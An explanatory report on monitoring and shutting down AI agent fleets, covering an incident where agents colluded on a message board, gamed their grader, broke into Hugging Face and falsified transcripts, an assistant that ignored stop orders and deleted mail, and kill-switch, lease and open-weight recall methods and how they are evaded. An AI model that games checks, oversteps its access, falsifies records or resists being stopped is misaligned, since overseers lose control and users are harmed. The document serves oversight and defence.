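Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how a large group of AI agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined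 an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They tried to trick the program that marked their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that program worked. The effort was pointless, because the agents had wrongly assumed that the program would check how they got their answers.

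On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the agents got in. Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's account, dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, which would make the delay 11 days. Paganini (2026) relays a *Reuters* report that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it.

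There were earlier signs in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were.

OpenAI had monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the software would detect something unfamiliar.

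### What checks on single agents miss

A fairly small random sample of transcripts could have found agents that were taking part. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, which fits the investigators' "tens of thousands". The 1,200 on the message board would be 4% of them, and 74 randomly chosen transcripts would give a 95% chance of including at least one from that group. But only a little over 50 agents had joined within the first few hours, when stopping them would have been easiest. If all 30,000 had been running by then, the same chance would have required about 1,800 transcripts, many of them extremely long.

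Starting with the agents most likely to cause trouble would have been a better plan. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The administrator of the invented fleet could also start with assistants that keep failing at a task.

Someone who found one of these transcripts might still have misjudged it, because the agents had divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. When the investigators picked 30 runs at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Other agents ruined their own runs to gather information for the group. A reviewer who looked only at the results would have taken these runs for ordinary failures.

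The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew soon joined it. Testing an agent alone would not reveal how it responds to such pressure, so auditors also need tests in which other agents urge it to break the rules. Test results from the day before the attack would also have been of little use, even if they had shown no problems.

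Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. All the cases found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. It is safer to compare an agent's own record with one that the agent can't change, such as a mail provider's log of what an assistant sent.

Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that monitoring should combine information from many agents, because some behaviour is a problem only when a group does it. Suppose each assistant in the invented fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of visiting a particular obscure website on any day. The administrator would expect about one visit a day from the whole fleet. If 40 assistants visit it on the same day, something has probably caused them all to do so. A check of any one of the 40 would find only a single visit, which would not look odd. The cause may be harmless,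 such as a software update that downloads a file from the site, but it is worth investigating.

The administrator would find this harder than OpenAI, which had every agent's transcript on its own systems. The fleet's records are on computers in 100 offices and contain customers' private mail. A tally of the addresses the assistants contact would reveal much less than their full logs, but customers would still have to agree to it. The assistants also already have internet access and email, so they could exchange messages without breaking through any barrier. But they have less reason to conspire, because they are not all stuck on impossible exercises.

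AI can help with all this reading, but it can make the same mistakes as the agents it is checking. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the attacking agents had used the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. An administrator could reduce this risk by checking the fleet with a different company's model and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that model classified as harmless.

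## Stopping copies that depend on a server, an account or updates

If the checks show that assistants in the invented fleet are forwarding customers' private mail to strangers, the administrator will want to stop them quickly. Taking away something the assistants need, such as their model or their access to the mailbox, is usually more reliable than sending each one a message telling it to stop. The model may misinterpret the message, fail to follow it or not receive it until a job is finished.

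### A user who could not stop her assistant

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked her OpenClaw assistant to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Willison reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the runtime shortens a long conversation so that the model can still read it. The assistant lost her original instruction in the process and began deleting mail.

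Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The assistant carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the assistant afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the host. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The assistant apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but another compaction could remove that promise too.

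At about the same time, OpenClaw's developers added more phrases that make the runtime itself abort a run. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new phrases, which would cover two of Yue's three messages. "Stop don't do anything" probably still wouldn't work, because the whole message has to match a phrase on the list.

This is an improvement because stopping the assistant no longer depends on the model interpreting the order correctly and following it. However, the message still has to reach a runtime that works properly, and an intruder could edit the list. Removing access doesn't require the assistant's cooperation. Yue's assistant was working in Gmail, so she could probably have used her phone to revoke its access to the account and stop the deletions.

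### Five ways to remove what an assistant needs

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch can turn AI off, because the strongest systems run across many computers. Companies are instead trying layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. The administrator of the invented fleet can combine five methods, and different people control each one.

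| Method | Who acts | How fast it works | What keeps running | What else may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End access to the model | The provider, a reseller or the account's owner | At the next request, often within seconds | The runtime, scripts it has already started, and any assistant that has another model | Everything else on the same account |
| Revoke credentials | The owner or the service that issued them | Often at once, though some tokens work until they expire | The assistant, with whatever access it has left | People and programs that share the login |
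| Push a disabling update | The publisher of the runtime | Within minutes on some copies, never on others | Copies that don't install it | Work in progress |
| Disable an add-on | The marketplace, the author or the owner | At once for new downloads, slowly for installed copies | Everything except that add-on | Tasks that need it |
| Let a lease expire | Whoever runs the renewal server | By the end of the lease | Copies whose lease check somebody has removed | The whole fleet, if the server fails |

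### Ending access to the model

An assistant that loses access to its model can't decide what to do next, but a script it has already started can keep running without the model. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If that loop was running as a script on her Mac mini, closing her model account would not have stopped it.

Some assistants switch to another model. OpenClaw lets an owner list several fallbacks, and version 2026.2.24 fixed a fault that could leave an assistant stuck when its main model was unavailable. The assistant now tries the rest of the list. Owners want this because providers have outages, but it also makes closing one account less likely to stop an assistant.

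Organisations also have good reasons to prepare a replacement for their model provider. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests that organisations ask whether they could switch to computers they control if their provider refused to process their material during an incident. A company that could switch is better prepared for an attack, but its provider is less able to stop its agents.

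A provider can also change a hosted model without ending access to it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering. It did this on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

An assistant that stops because it has lost access to its model can start again if access returns. In June 2026 a temporary block affected new Anthropic models. An assistant that relied only on a blocked model would have failed until the block ended. It could then have resumed work without anyone deciding that it should, because its runtime and credentials would still have been in place.

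If all 700 hosted assistants in the invented fleet share one account key, the administrator can't use this method to stop one office's assistants without stopping all the others. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, recommends a separate key for each agent. Separate keys also make it easier to see which agent is running up charges.

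### Revoking credentials

If assistants are leaking mail, revoking their access to the mailboxes addresses the leak directly. The assistants can still work on anything else they have access to, which is useful if only one service is at risk. But an assistant that can run commands may find another credential on the same computer, such as a login saved in the browser.

The work also adds up. SANS asks organisations how long it would take them to replace every credential, for people and programs alike, and when they last did it for real rather than on paper. If each of the 1,000 assistants has five credentials and revoking one takes two minutes, one person would need:

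1,000 × 5 × 2 = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

That is about four working weeks. A script could do it much faster where the services allow scripts, but the company would first need an accurate list of the credentials.

An access broker avoids much of this work. Greene has used one called Infisical, which grants agents access when they need it without showing them the credentials. The administrator can then cut off an assistant's access in one place. But if the broker fails, every assistant that relies on it loses access.

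Revoking an agent's obvious keys may still leave it with indirect access. Will Pocknell, director of cybersecurity at the technology firm Insight, told IT Brew about agents that have an identity in Microsoft's Entra directory and can also use Google Cloud. A setting in Google Cloud makes it accept Entra's tokens, and an administrator has to remove that setting separately.

### Pushing an update

A disabling update is a new version of the runtime that will not start, or starts without its tools. It can reach assistants behind a firewall because they fetch it themselves. It has no effect on copies that never install it, and most OpenClaw copies did not install the first important security fix.

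Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* dates that fix, version 2026.1.29, to 29 January 2026. The update closed three serious holes, including the stolen-token flaw. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* supports Simonovich's account of a malicious web page. It adds that even an assistant that accepts only local connections is at risk, because the attack goes through the owner's browser. The 200 hidden assistants in the invented fleet would therefore have needed such a fix too.

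SecurityScorecard published its scan 11 days after the fix came out. A copy's control page shows which of the project's three names it was using, and *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which disputes several of the firm's other claims, gives the shares:

| Name on the control page | Share of exposed copies | Did it have the January fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot, until 27 January | 39.5% | Almost certainly not |
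| Moltbot, 27 to 30 January | 38.5% | Probably not, apart from copies of the last version under that name |
| OpenClaw, from 30 January | 22.0% | Probably |

Between 39.5% and 78% of the exposed copies lacked the fix, and the true figure is probably closer to 78%. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* treats all 78% as unprotected.

SecurityScorecard flagged a much smaller share, 35.4%, as vulnerable to attackers running commands. HEAL Security's figures of 15,200 panels and 42,900 addresses give the same percentage. SecurityScorecard may have flagged only copies whose version or settings it could confirm, but that is a guess.

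*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, six days earlier, had found the newest name on only 8.8% of copies. The increase is weak evidence that owners were updating quickly, because the later scan found more copies altogether. It found about 31,000 under the two older names, compared with about 16,000 in the earlier scan. New installations would also have raised the newest name's share without anybody updating an old copy. Xu and colleagues, who followed individual addresses running Ollama, found that very few upgraded.

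OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater in version 2026.2.22, more than three weeks after the January fix. The updater was off by default and still is, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*. When an owner turns it on, it works only if the runtime is a managed service, a background program that can restart safely after an update. A runtime started by hand in a terminal window only displays a notice that a new version exists, and nobody will read that notice on a forgotten computer.

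Automatic updates are fairly quick where they work. When an update is due, OpenClaw waits for current work to finish and then counts down for one minute. After 15 minutes it starts the update even if work remains. An administrator can postpone this once, by an hour, so the wait is at most about 75 minutes. That excludes time when the computer is off and the delay OpenClaw adds to stagger stable releases. Staggering limits the damage from a faulty version but would slow an urgent stop.

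An update can also disable the updater by mistake. Zed's *Auto Update Post-Mortem* describes how the company, which makes a code editor, released versions with this kind of fault. Zed had to email the users who had shared their addresses and post on social media to ask people to update. The administrator of the invented fleet should make sure that a disabling update leaves the updater running. Otherwise, nobody can undo a mistaken shutdown without going to the computers.

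One update doesn't protect a copy for long. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May, nearly six a day. Some were surely minor, and one new version can fix many flaws. Still, a copy last updated in January could have had many publicly known weaknesses by May.

### Disabling an add-on

Sometimes the fault is in an add-on, and the rest of the assistant can safely keep working. A marketplace can withdraw the add-on within minutes, but this doesn't remove it from computers that already have it. Someone has to uninstall it there, or the runtime has to check a list of banned add-ons. Replacing it with a safe version may not work, because some older OpenClaw plug-ins stay fixed at one version until the owner runs a command to release them, according to OpenClaw's guide to updating.

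Add-ons that fetch their instructions from a website are easier to disable. Whoever controls the site can replace the file with one that does nothing, and an assistant that checks every four hours will have the harmless version within four hours. If the site changes hands, the new owner could send harmful instructions in the same way.

Disabling add-ons is a good response to one known to be bad, but a poor way to make a fleet safe in general, because many bad add-ons go undetected. *After the Party* (2026) examined OpenClaw's add-on registry between March and July 2026, when the number of add-ons nearly doubled. Measured against a reference standard, the security scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the add-ons they should have. A majority vote among the scanners was not a reliable substitute, and users' comments were too sparse to help much.

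### Letting a lease expire

All these methods need somebody to notice a problem and act. With a lease, the assistant instead stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run, so leases are well suited to orphaned instances.

Suppose the company's server gives each assistant in the invented fleet a signed permit that lasts 72 hours, and each assistant renews its permit every 24 hours. The runtime does not act without a valid permit. If the administrator stops issuing permits, each assistant stops working 48 to 72 hours later, depending on when it last renewed.

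Designers also have to decide what an assistant does if the server goes down by accident. An assistant that fails closed stops when its permit runs out, whatever the reason. One that fails open keeps working when it can't reach the server, and stops only if the server answers with a refusal.

If the fleet fails closed, an outage of up to 48 hours stops nobody. A longer one stops more and more assistants as their permits run out. With L for the length of the permit, r for the time between renewals and T for the length of the outage, the share that has stopped is:

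(T − (L − r)) / r, for T between L − r and L

After 60 hours this is (60 − 48) / 24 = 0.5, so 500 healthy assistants have stopped.

| What happens | If assistants fail closed | If assistants fail open |
|---|---|---|
| The server is down for 60 hours | 500 of the 1,000 stop | None stop |
| The company refuses to renew | All stop within 72 hours | Those that receive the refusal stop within 72 hours |
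| An intruder blocks an assistant's connection to the server | It stops within 72 hours | It keeps running |
| The company goes bankrupt and its server disappears | All stop within 72 hours | All keep running |

A shorter permit lets the administrator stop copies sooner but leaves less time to repair the server. With two-hour permits renewed hourly, the administrator could stop the whole fleet within two hours, but a 90-minute server outage would stop half the copies.

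Failing closed, which means stopping when the lease can't be renewed, seems the better default for assistants that can send mail or spend money. A lease that lets the assistant keep running gives no protection against a bankrupt owner or a careful intruder. Failing closed is a worse choice when stopping the assistant would put people in danger. A compromise is to let an assistant with an expired lease keep reading and answering its owner, but not contact anyone else or change anything.

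Whoever administers the computer can get around a lease that the runtime checks by removing the check or perhaps setting the clock back. A mail token that expires unless the company renews it is harder to get around, because the mail service enforces the expiry on its own servers.

### How many of the 1,000 still run

The invented fleet has no leases, so the administrator begins with the model. Of the 700 assistants on the hosted model, 100 can switch to another provider:

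700 − 100 = 600 stop

The company then sends a disabling update to the 300 local ones, and 60% of them accept it:

300 × 0.6 = 180 stop, and 120 remain

100 + 120 = 220 still run

The administrator could also send the update to the 100 copies that switched provider. If 60% of those accepted it too, 40 of them would remain, and the total would fall to 160.

Sending the update again to the 120 local copies may not achieve much. Some were probably switched off the first time and will install it later. Others belong to owners who have turned updates off, or had them turned off by intruders, and will not install it however often it is sent.

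The 600 are also only partly stopped. Their runtimes still work and still hold passwords, so anyone who adds a new model key to one of them can start it again. They may keep sending heartbeats, which are short status messages that the runtime can send without a model. An administrator who counted heartbeats could therefore wrongly conclude that ending model access had done nothing. Mail providers' logs would be a better test, since they record what the assistants do.

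Revoking credentials would limit what the last 220 assistants can do. Each has five credentials, so revoking all 1,100 would take about 37 hours at the same two minutes apiece. The assistants would keep running but could no longer read or send customers' mail.

### When the shutdown does the harm

A dental practice that relies on an assistant to book appointments may not discover that the assistant has stopped until patients complain. Other software may also depend on the assistant's work. UC Today, a news site about workplace technology, gives the example of a meeting assistant that writes summaries into a company's customer records, where other people and programs use them. Stopping an assistant halfway through a job can be worse than letting it finish or never starting the job, for instance if it has paid a bill but not recorded the payment.

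Automatic shutdowns make such mistakes more likely. Suppose the company stopped every assistant that missed one daily heartbeat. If five tampered assistants and about 55 healthy ones were silent on an ordinary day, it would stop about 11 healthy assistants for each tampered one. It is safer to begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as suspending an account rather than deleting it.

An attacker could also use the shutdown system. Someone who took over the renewal server could threaten to stop all 1,000 assistants unless the company paid, or could stop the ones that watch for suspicious mail just before an attack. Control of the update server would be worse, because an update can make the assistants do almost anything, while the renewal server can only stop them or let them keep running. The company should therefore keep the two servers separate, with different keys.

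Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make both mistakes and hijacking less likely. So would stopping ten assistants first and checking the result before stopping the rest. Both precautions would delay the shutdown, which matters if the assistants are leaking mail. The company could, for example, let one person cut off outgoing mail immediately but require two to disable all the assistants. The government's power to order a shutdown raises separate questions about who has to carry out the order.

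### Stand-down drills

A company that has never tried to stop its agents doesn't know how long it would take. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until a stand-down drill has confirmed that the agents will stop when told to. This is sensible for agents that can move money or change equipment settings, but demanding for a firm with one assistant that sorts newsletters.

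In the invented fleet, the administrator could give some assistants a harmless task that takes an hour, and order them to stop after ten minutes. The drill would then check several things separately:

- how long after the order each assistant took its last action, according to a log that it can't edit
- whether the services now refuse its old credentials
- whether any sub-agents, scripts or scheduled tasks are still running
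- whether it stays stopped past the time when it would normally wake up again

An assistant could pass the first check and fail the others, for example if it agreed to stop while a script it had started kept deleting files. The administrator should also repeat the drill with the main model unavailable, to find out which assistants switch to another model.

Agents that work together need to go through shutdown drills together. In the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's agents had paused, but a message from another agent led it to continue. A drill could include an agent that keeps urging the others to finish the task. If its messages restart them, the company needs to remove their access rather than rely on the order to stop.

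SANS also proposes picking a service account at random and timing how long people take to find out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, so many agents use one.

A drill will miss any orphaned instance that is on no list, and an assistant that stops during a harmless exercise may not stop in the middle of a long, real job. Yue's request worked on her test inbox but failed on her real one. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. For today's office assistants, a drill is more likely to find ordinary faults, such as a password that nobody remembered to revoke.

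### Retiring an agent

Most agents are retired for ordinary reasons, such as a better product or a finished project. IT Brew cites a KPMG survey from the second quarter of 2026 of more than 200 senior leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, in which 53% had adopted agents. Many of those companies will eventually have to retire some.

Guy Bourgault, who runs agent services at the technology firm Concentrix, advises starting with an audit of who used the agent over the last 60 days, what started it and which other agents it dealt with. The company can then work out who will be affected and plan a replacement. A 60-day audit can miss infrequent tasks, however. It has about a two-in-three chance of catching a task that runs once a quarter (60 / 91 ≈ 0.66) and a one-in-six chance of catching one that runs once a year.

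Next, Bourgault would deactivate the agent without deleting it, and archive its prompts, reference material and safety rules, so that the company can restore it quickly if something breaks. The administrator also has to revoke the agent's keys and tokens at each service. Even a single agent can leave several things behind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers who want to remove its DevOps Agent to delete the agent's workspace, two access roles and any policies they created for it.

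Pocknell goes further than Bourgault and describes cleaning up an agent's files and records almost as if it had never existed. The company could avoid a conflict between the two approaches by keeping an archive without credentials for a fixed period, long enough to include the next quarterly or yearly task, and then deleting it. It should probably keep logs of the agent's actions for longer, because a customer may complain about a message months after the agent that sent it is gone.

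## Recalling open-weight copies from private computers

Closing accounts, revoking passwords and sending updates do not remove the model itself. In the invented fleet, 300 assistants run an open-weight model stored on the customers' own disks. If the model's developer finds a serious fault in it, the developer can withdraw the model, which ends further supply. A recall would have to retrieve or disable the copies people already have, and nobody knows how to do that with open weights.

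### Why a downloaded model stays downloaded

Model weights are ordinary files. Once they are on a disk, the model can run offline, so no server can stop it by refusing a request. Every copy is identical to the original. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer could supply the weights with a program that checks with a server before each run, but a user can load the same weights into other software that skips the check. Training a restriction into the weights works a little better. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences that outside testers have examined survive several hundred steps of hostile further training. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Those tests covered harmful behaviour, not expiry dates, but an expiry date trained into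 a model would probably be no harder to remove.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a published open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could undo its flawed GPT-4o update but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

Even owners who willingly delete a model can't prove that they have. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem, partly because training alone leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved checkpoints. If all the customers in the invented fleet agreed to delete the faulty model, the administrator could inspect 300 disks and still not know whether a copy remained in a backup or on a drive in somebody's drawer.

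### What withdrawal still achieves

If sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, many casual users with bad intentions face a significant barrier, according to Bengio and colleagues, though determined ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Withdrawing a model usually ends support for it too, and a company choosing a model for its customers will probably prefer one whose developer still fixes its faults.

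Microsoft's researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. They said they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new procedure. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority adds that the model's Discord channel appeared to contain a link to several more copies.

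Some people could use WizardLM-2 without downloading it. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers on its own servers, had put it online shortly before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept offering the model and published its own toxicity tests. WizardLM-2 was a further-trained version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, so deleting WizardLM-2 did not affect the original model.

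Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 over a missed test, not a known danger, so people had little reason to respect the decision. They might be slower to repost a model that its developer had called dangerous, although the warning would also attract anyone looking for a dangerous model. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of 3 million downloads a month, people would download a model about 4,100 times an hour, or more than 20,000 times in five hours, and any one of them could make it available again by reposting their copy.

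Google withdrew Gemma only partly in 2025, after the model made up a false claim about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, who accused the model of defamation. Google removed it from AI Studio, a website for developers, but kept it available to developers' own programs, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company had never intended. In a second letter on 21 November, which her office (2025) published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, Blackburn complained that Google had failed to respond meaningfully.

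Gemma is an open-weight model, so anyone with a copy could keep asking it the same question on their own computer. Removing Gemma from AI Studio was still reasonable, because the people least likely to know that a model can invent facts were probably using it there.

If the developer withdrew the model used in the invented fleet, the withdrawal itself would not stop any of the 300 assistants. The company's technicians would find it harder to install the model at new offices, and some customers might hear the news and ask for a replacement. An orphaned instance would keep running, because nobody responsible for it would read the announcement.

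### What a developer can decide before release

Because a release is permanent, Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones beforehand. A green-zone model poses an acceptable risk even if someone maliciously alters it, and its developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should not be published. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on others to act, such as the sites that host it.

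How much control the developer keeps depends on what it puts on the user's computer.

| Form of release | What the user's computer holds | Could the developer later stop the 300 copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Full download | All the weights | No |
| Staged release, while the model is still on the developer's servers | None of the weights | Yes |
| Split model | Some of the weights | Yes, unless somebody has rebuilt the missing part |
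| Hardware-locked model | Weights that run only on approved chips | Only if the approval needs renewing and nobody has broken the lock |
| Encrypted model | Weights that work only on questions the developer has encrypted | Yes, unless somebody has broken the encryption |

Casper and colleagues don't count the last three as open-weight releases, because users can't run the whole model independently. They discuss these three as possible steps toward an open-weight release.

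In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of testers and widens access if nothing goes wrong. It can also let testers train the model further on its servers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer doing this would usually not block harmful training data, to see how people might misuse the model once they have the weights.

The drawbacks are delay and the expense of running the servers, and a small group will miss rare problems. If one user in 10,000 would run into a particular fault, 1,000 testers have only about a 10% chance of finding it. The developer would need about 30,000 testers for a 95% chance. Testers who receive the weights can also leak them. Barnett thinks the authorities might stop a leak from a small group but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made further copies. Once the developer publishes the weights, it has no more control over them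 than if it had published them on the first day.

A language model consists of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. In a split model, the developer publishes some layers and keeps the rest on its server. The user's computer runs the published layers, sends the results to the server and gets the server's results back. The two repeat this exchange for each token, or piece of a word, that the model writes. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges add 15 seconds to a 300-token reply. The model also no longer works offline.

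The known weakness is that an attacker may be able to rebuild the missing layers, or train a substitute that gives the same results. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Hiding more layers would presumably make this harder, but researchers don't yet know by how much for large models.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so files copied to another computer won't run there. Tse and colleagues describe a version in which the weights are encrypted and the graphics processor manages the key, though nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. Users would need suitable chips, which most old laptops lack, and Casper and colleagues warn that this requirement may be too expensive for smaller developers. Locking can also make models slower, because most of the protected areas available today are in a computer's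 main processor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites tests in which models ran about 12 times faster on a graphics processor.

A hardware lock also has to work on every chip. If one person extracts the unlocked weights from one computer, they can post them online for anyone to run without the lock. Barnett mentions side-channel attacks as a possible way to extract the weights. In these attacks, someone works out what a chip is calculating from clues such as how much power it uses, which is easier with physical access to the chip.

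The encrypted option relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, suppose someone encrypts 3 and 5 by multiplying each by a secret number, 7. A stranger can add the results, 21 and 35, to get 56 without knowing the secret. Anyone who knows the secret can then divide 56 by 7 to get 8, the sum of the original numbers. Real methods are much harder to break than this one.

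A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the ability to encrypt questions for it. The user's computer would do the heavy calculation, but every question would have to go through the developer first, so users would lose much of the privacy of a local model. The main obstacle is model size. Casper and colleagues report that current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion, thousands of times as many.

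Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. A model trained without material on a dangerous subject can still use a textbook that somebody gives it, and an assistant with web access could look the material up.

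Casper and colleagues also checked which precautions developers report. They read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released models in 2025. None of the ten mentioned staged deployment or any method for tracing a model's origin, such as watermarks. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of what happens when somebody tampers with the model.

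A developer may take precautions without writing about them. Practice may also be changing. The Chinese company Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the ten, later released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company.

### Control in the chips

A user can replace the software around a model much more easily than the chip that runs it, so some researchers want to put the controls in the chip. Gomes describes a proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). It would give each AI chip an additional processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that checks whether the chip's use follows certain rules. Depending on the design, the chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules.

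One possible rule is an expiring licence for the chip. The chip would check the licence itself, without an internet connection, and slow down or shut off if nobody renewed it. An owner with no connection could receive the renewal by physical delivery. Switching to different software wouldn't get around the check, because it is in the hardware.

However, a licence controls a chip rather than an assistant. Letting a dental practice's licences expire to stop a faulty model would also slow or stop any other program that uses the same chips, perhaps including the one that displays X-rays. The licensing authority would also become a target for attackers, as a lease server would.

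Gomes also proposes a rule that would bind the most capable models to approved instances, so that a copy of the files would not run as a second assistant. This would make it much easier to keep count of assistants, but the technology is at an early stage. One prototype that Gomes cites moved protected programs between machines without letting anyone clone them, but its published timings are for programs holding up to 16 kilobytes of data, and a one-terabyte model is more than 60 million times as large.

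These proposals would not reach consumer computers that people already own. Gomes accepts that FlexHEG would mainly go into new chips, that only parts of it might fit existing ones, and that older chips would keep running for years with few or no controls. The paper compares this with the end of leaded petrol, when governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years. The comparison is fair for data centres, which replace their chips often to stay competitive, but less encouraging for old laptops that people keep at home.

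The proposals are also mostly about machines other than private computers. Barnett wants location tracking in the next generation of AI chips, and fewer direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. The aim is mainly to control the training of new models, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, whereas running a finished model may take only a few. Smaller models need even less hardware, and Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed ones on consumer machines.

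Suppose lawmakers went further and required licensed chips in every new office computer. If the customers in the invented fleet replaced a fifth of their machines each year, 60 of the 300 local assistants would be on licensed chips after one year. After five years all 300 would be, but only if nobody kept an old computer. Orphaned instances are especially likely to be on computers that people keep and forget.

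### The dispute over copies nobody can recall

Many people want open weights because nobody can take them back. A company or government that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier that can raise its prices, change the model or close. Gomes is particularly concerned about poorer countries. By one count the paper cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 have any with graphics processors. China and the United States together have nearly as many of these centres as the rest of the world. A health ministry elsewhere can download an open model and keep using it even if its relations with either country worsen.

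Gomes also argues that restricting open weights could make people less safe by driving them to use AI where nobody can monitor it. As indirect evidence, the paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Both suggest that people get around bans, but neither measures whether restricting open weights would lead to more harm than publishing them.

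Researchers also benefit from open weights, since some studies of how a model works inside require them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best available. A developer could offer much of this by giving approved researchers access, as Tse and colleagues suggest, but it could also refuse its critics or end the access later. A permanent copy lets another team repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later.

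Permanent copies also offer some protection against censorship. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face took down several models that generated content of the Chinese president singing, but kept hosting similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder of the site removed one of the Xi models himself, on the grounds that making models for political purposes broke the terms of the underlying software. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them. But the same permanence also protects far worse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

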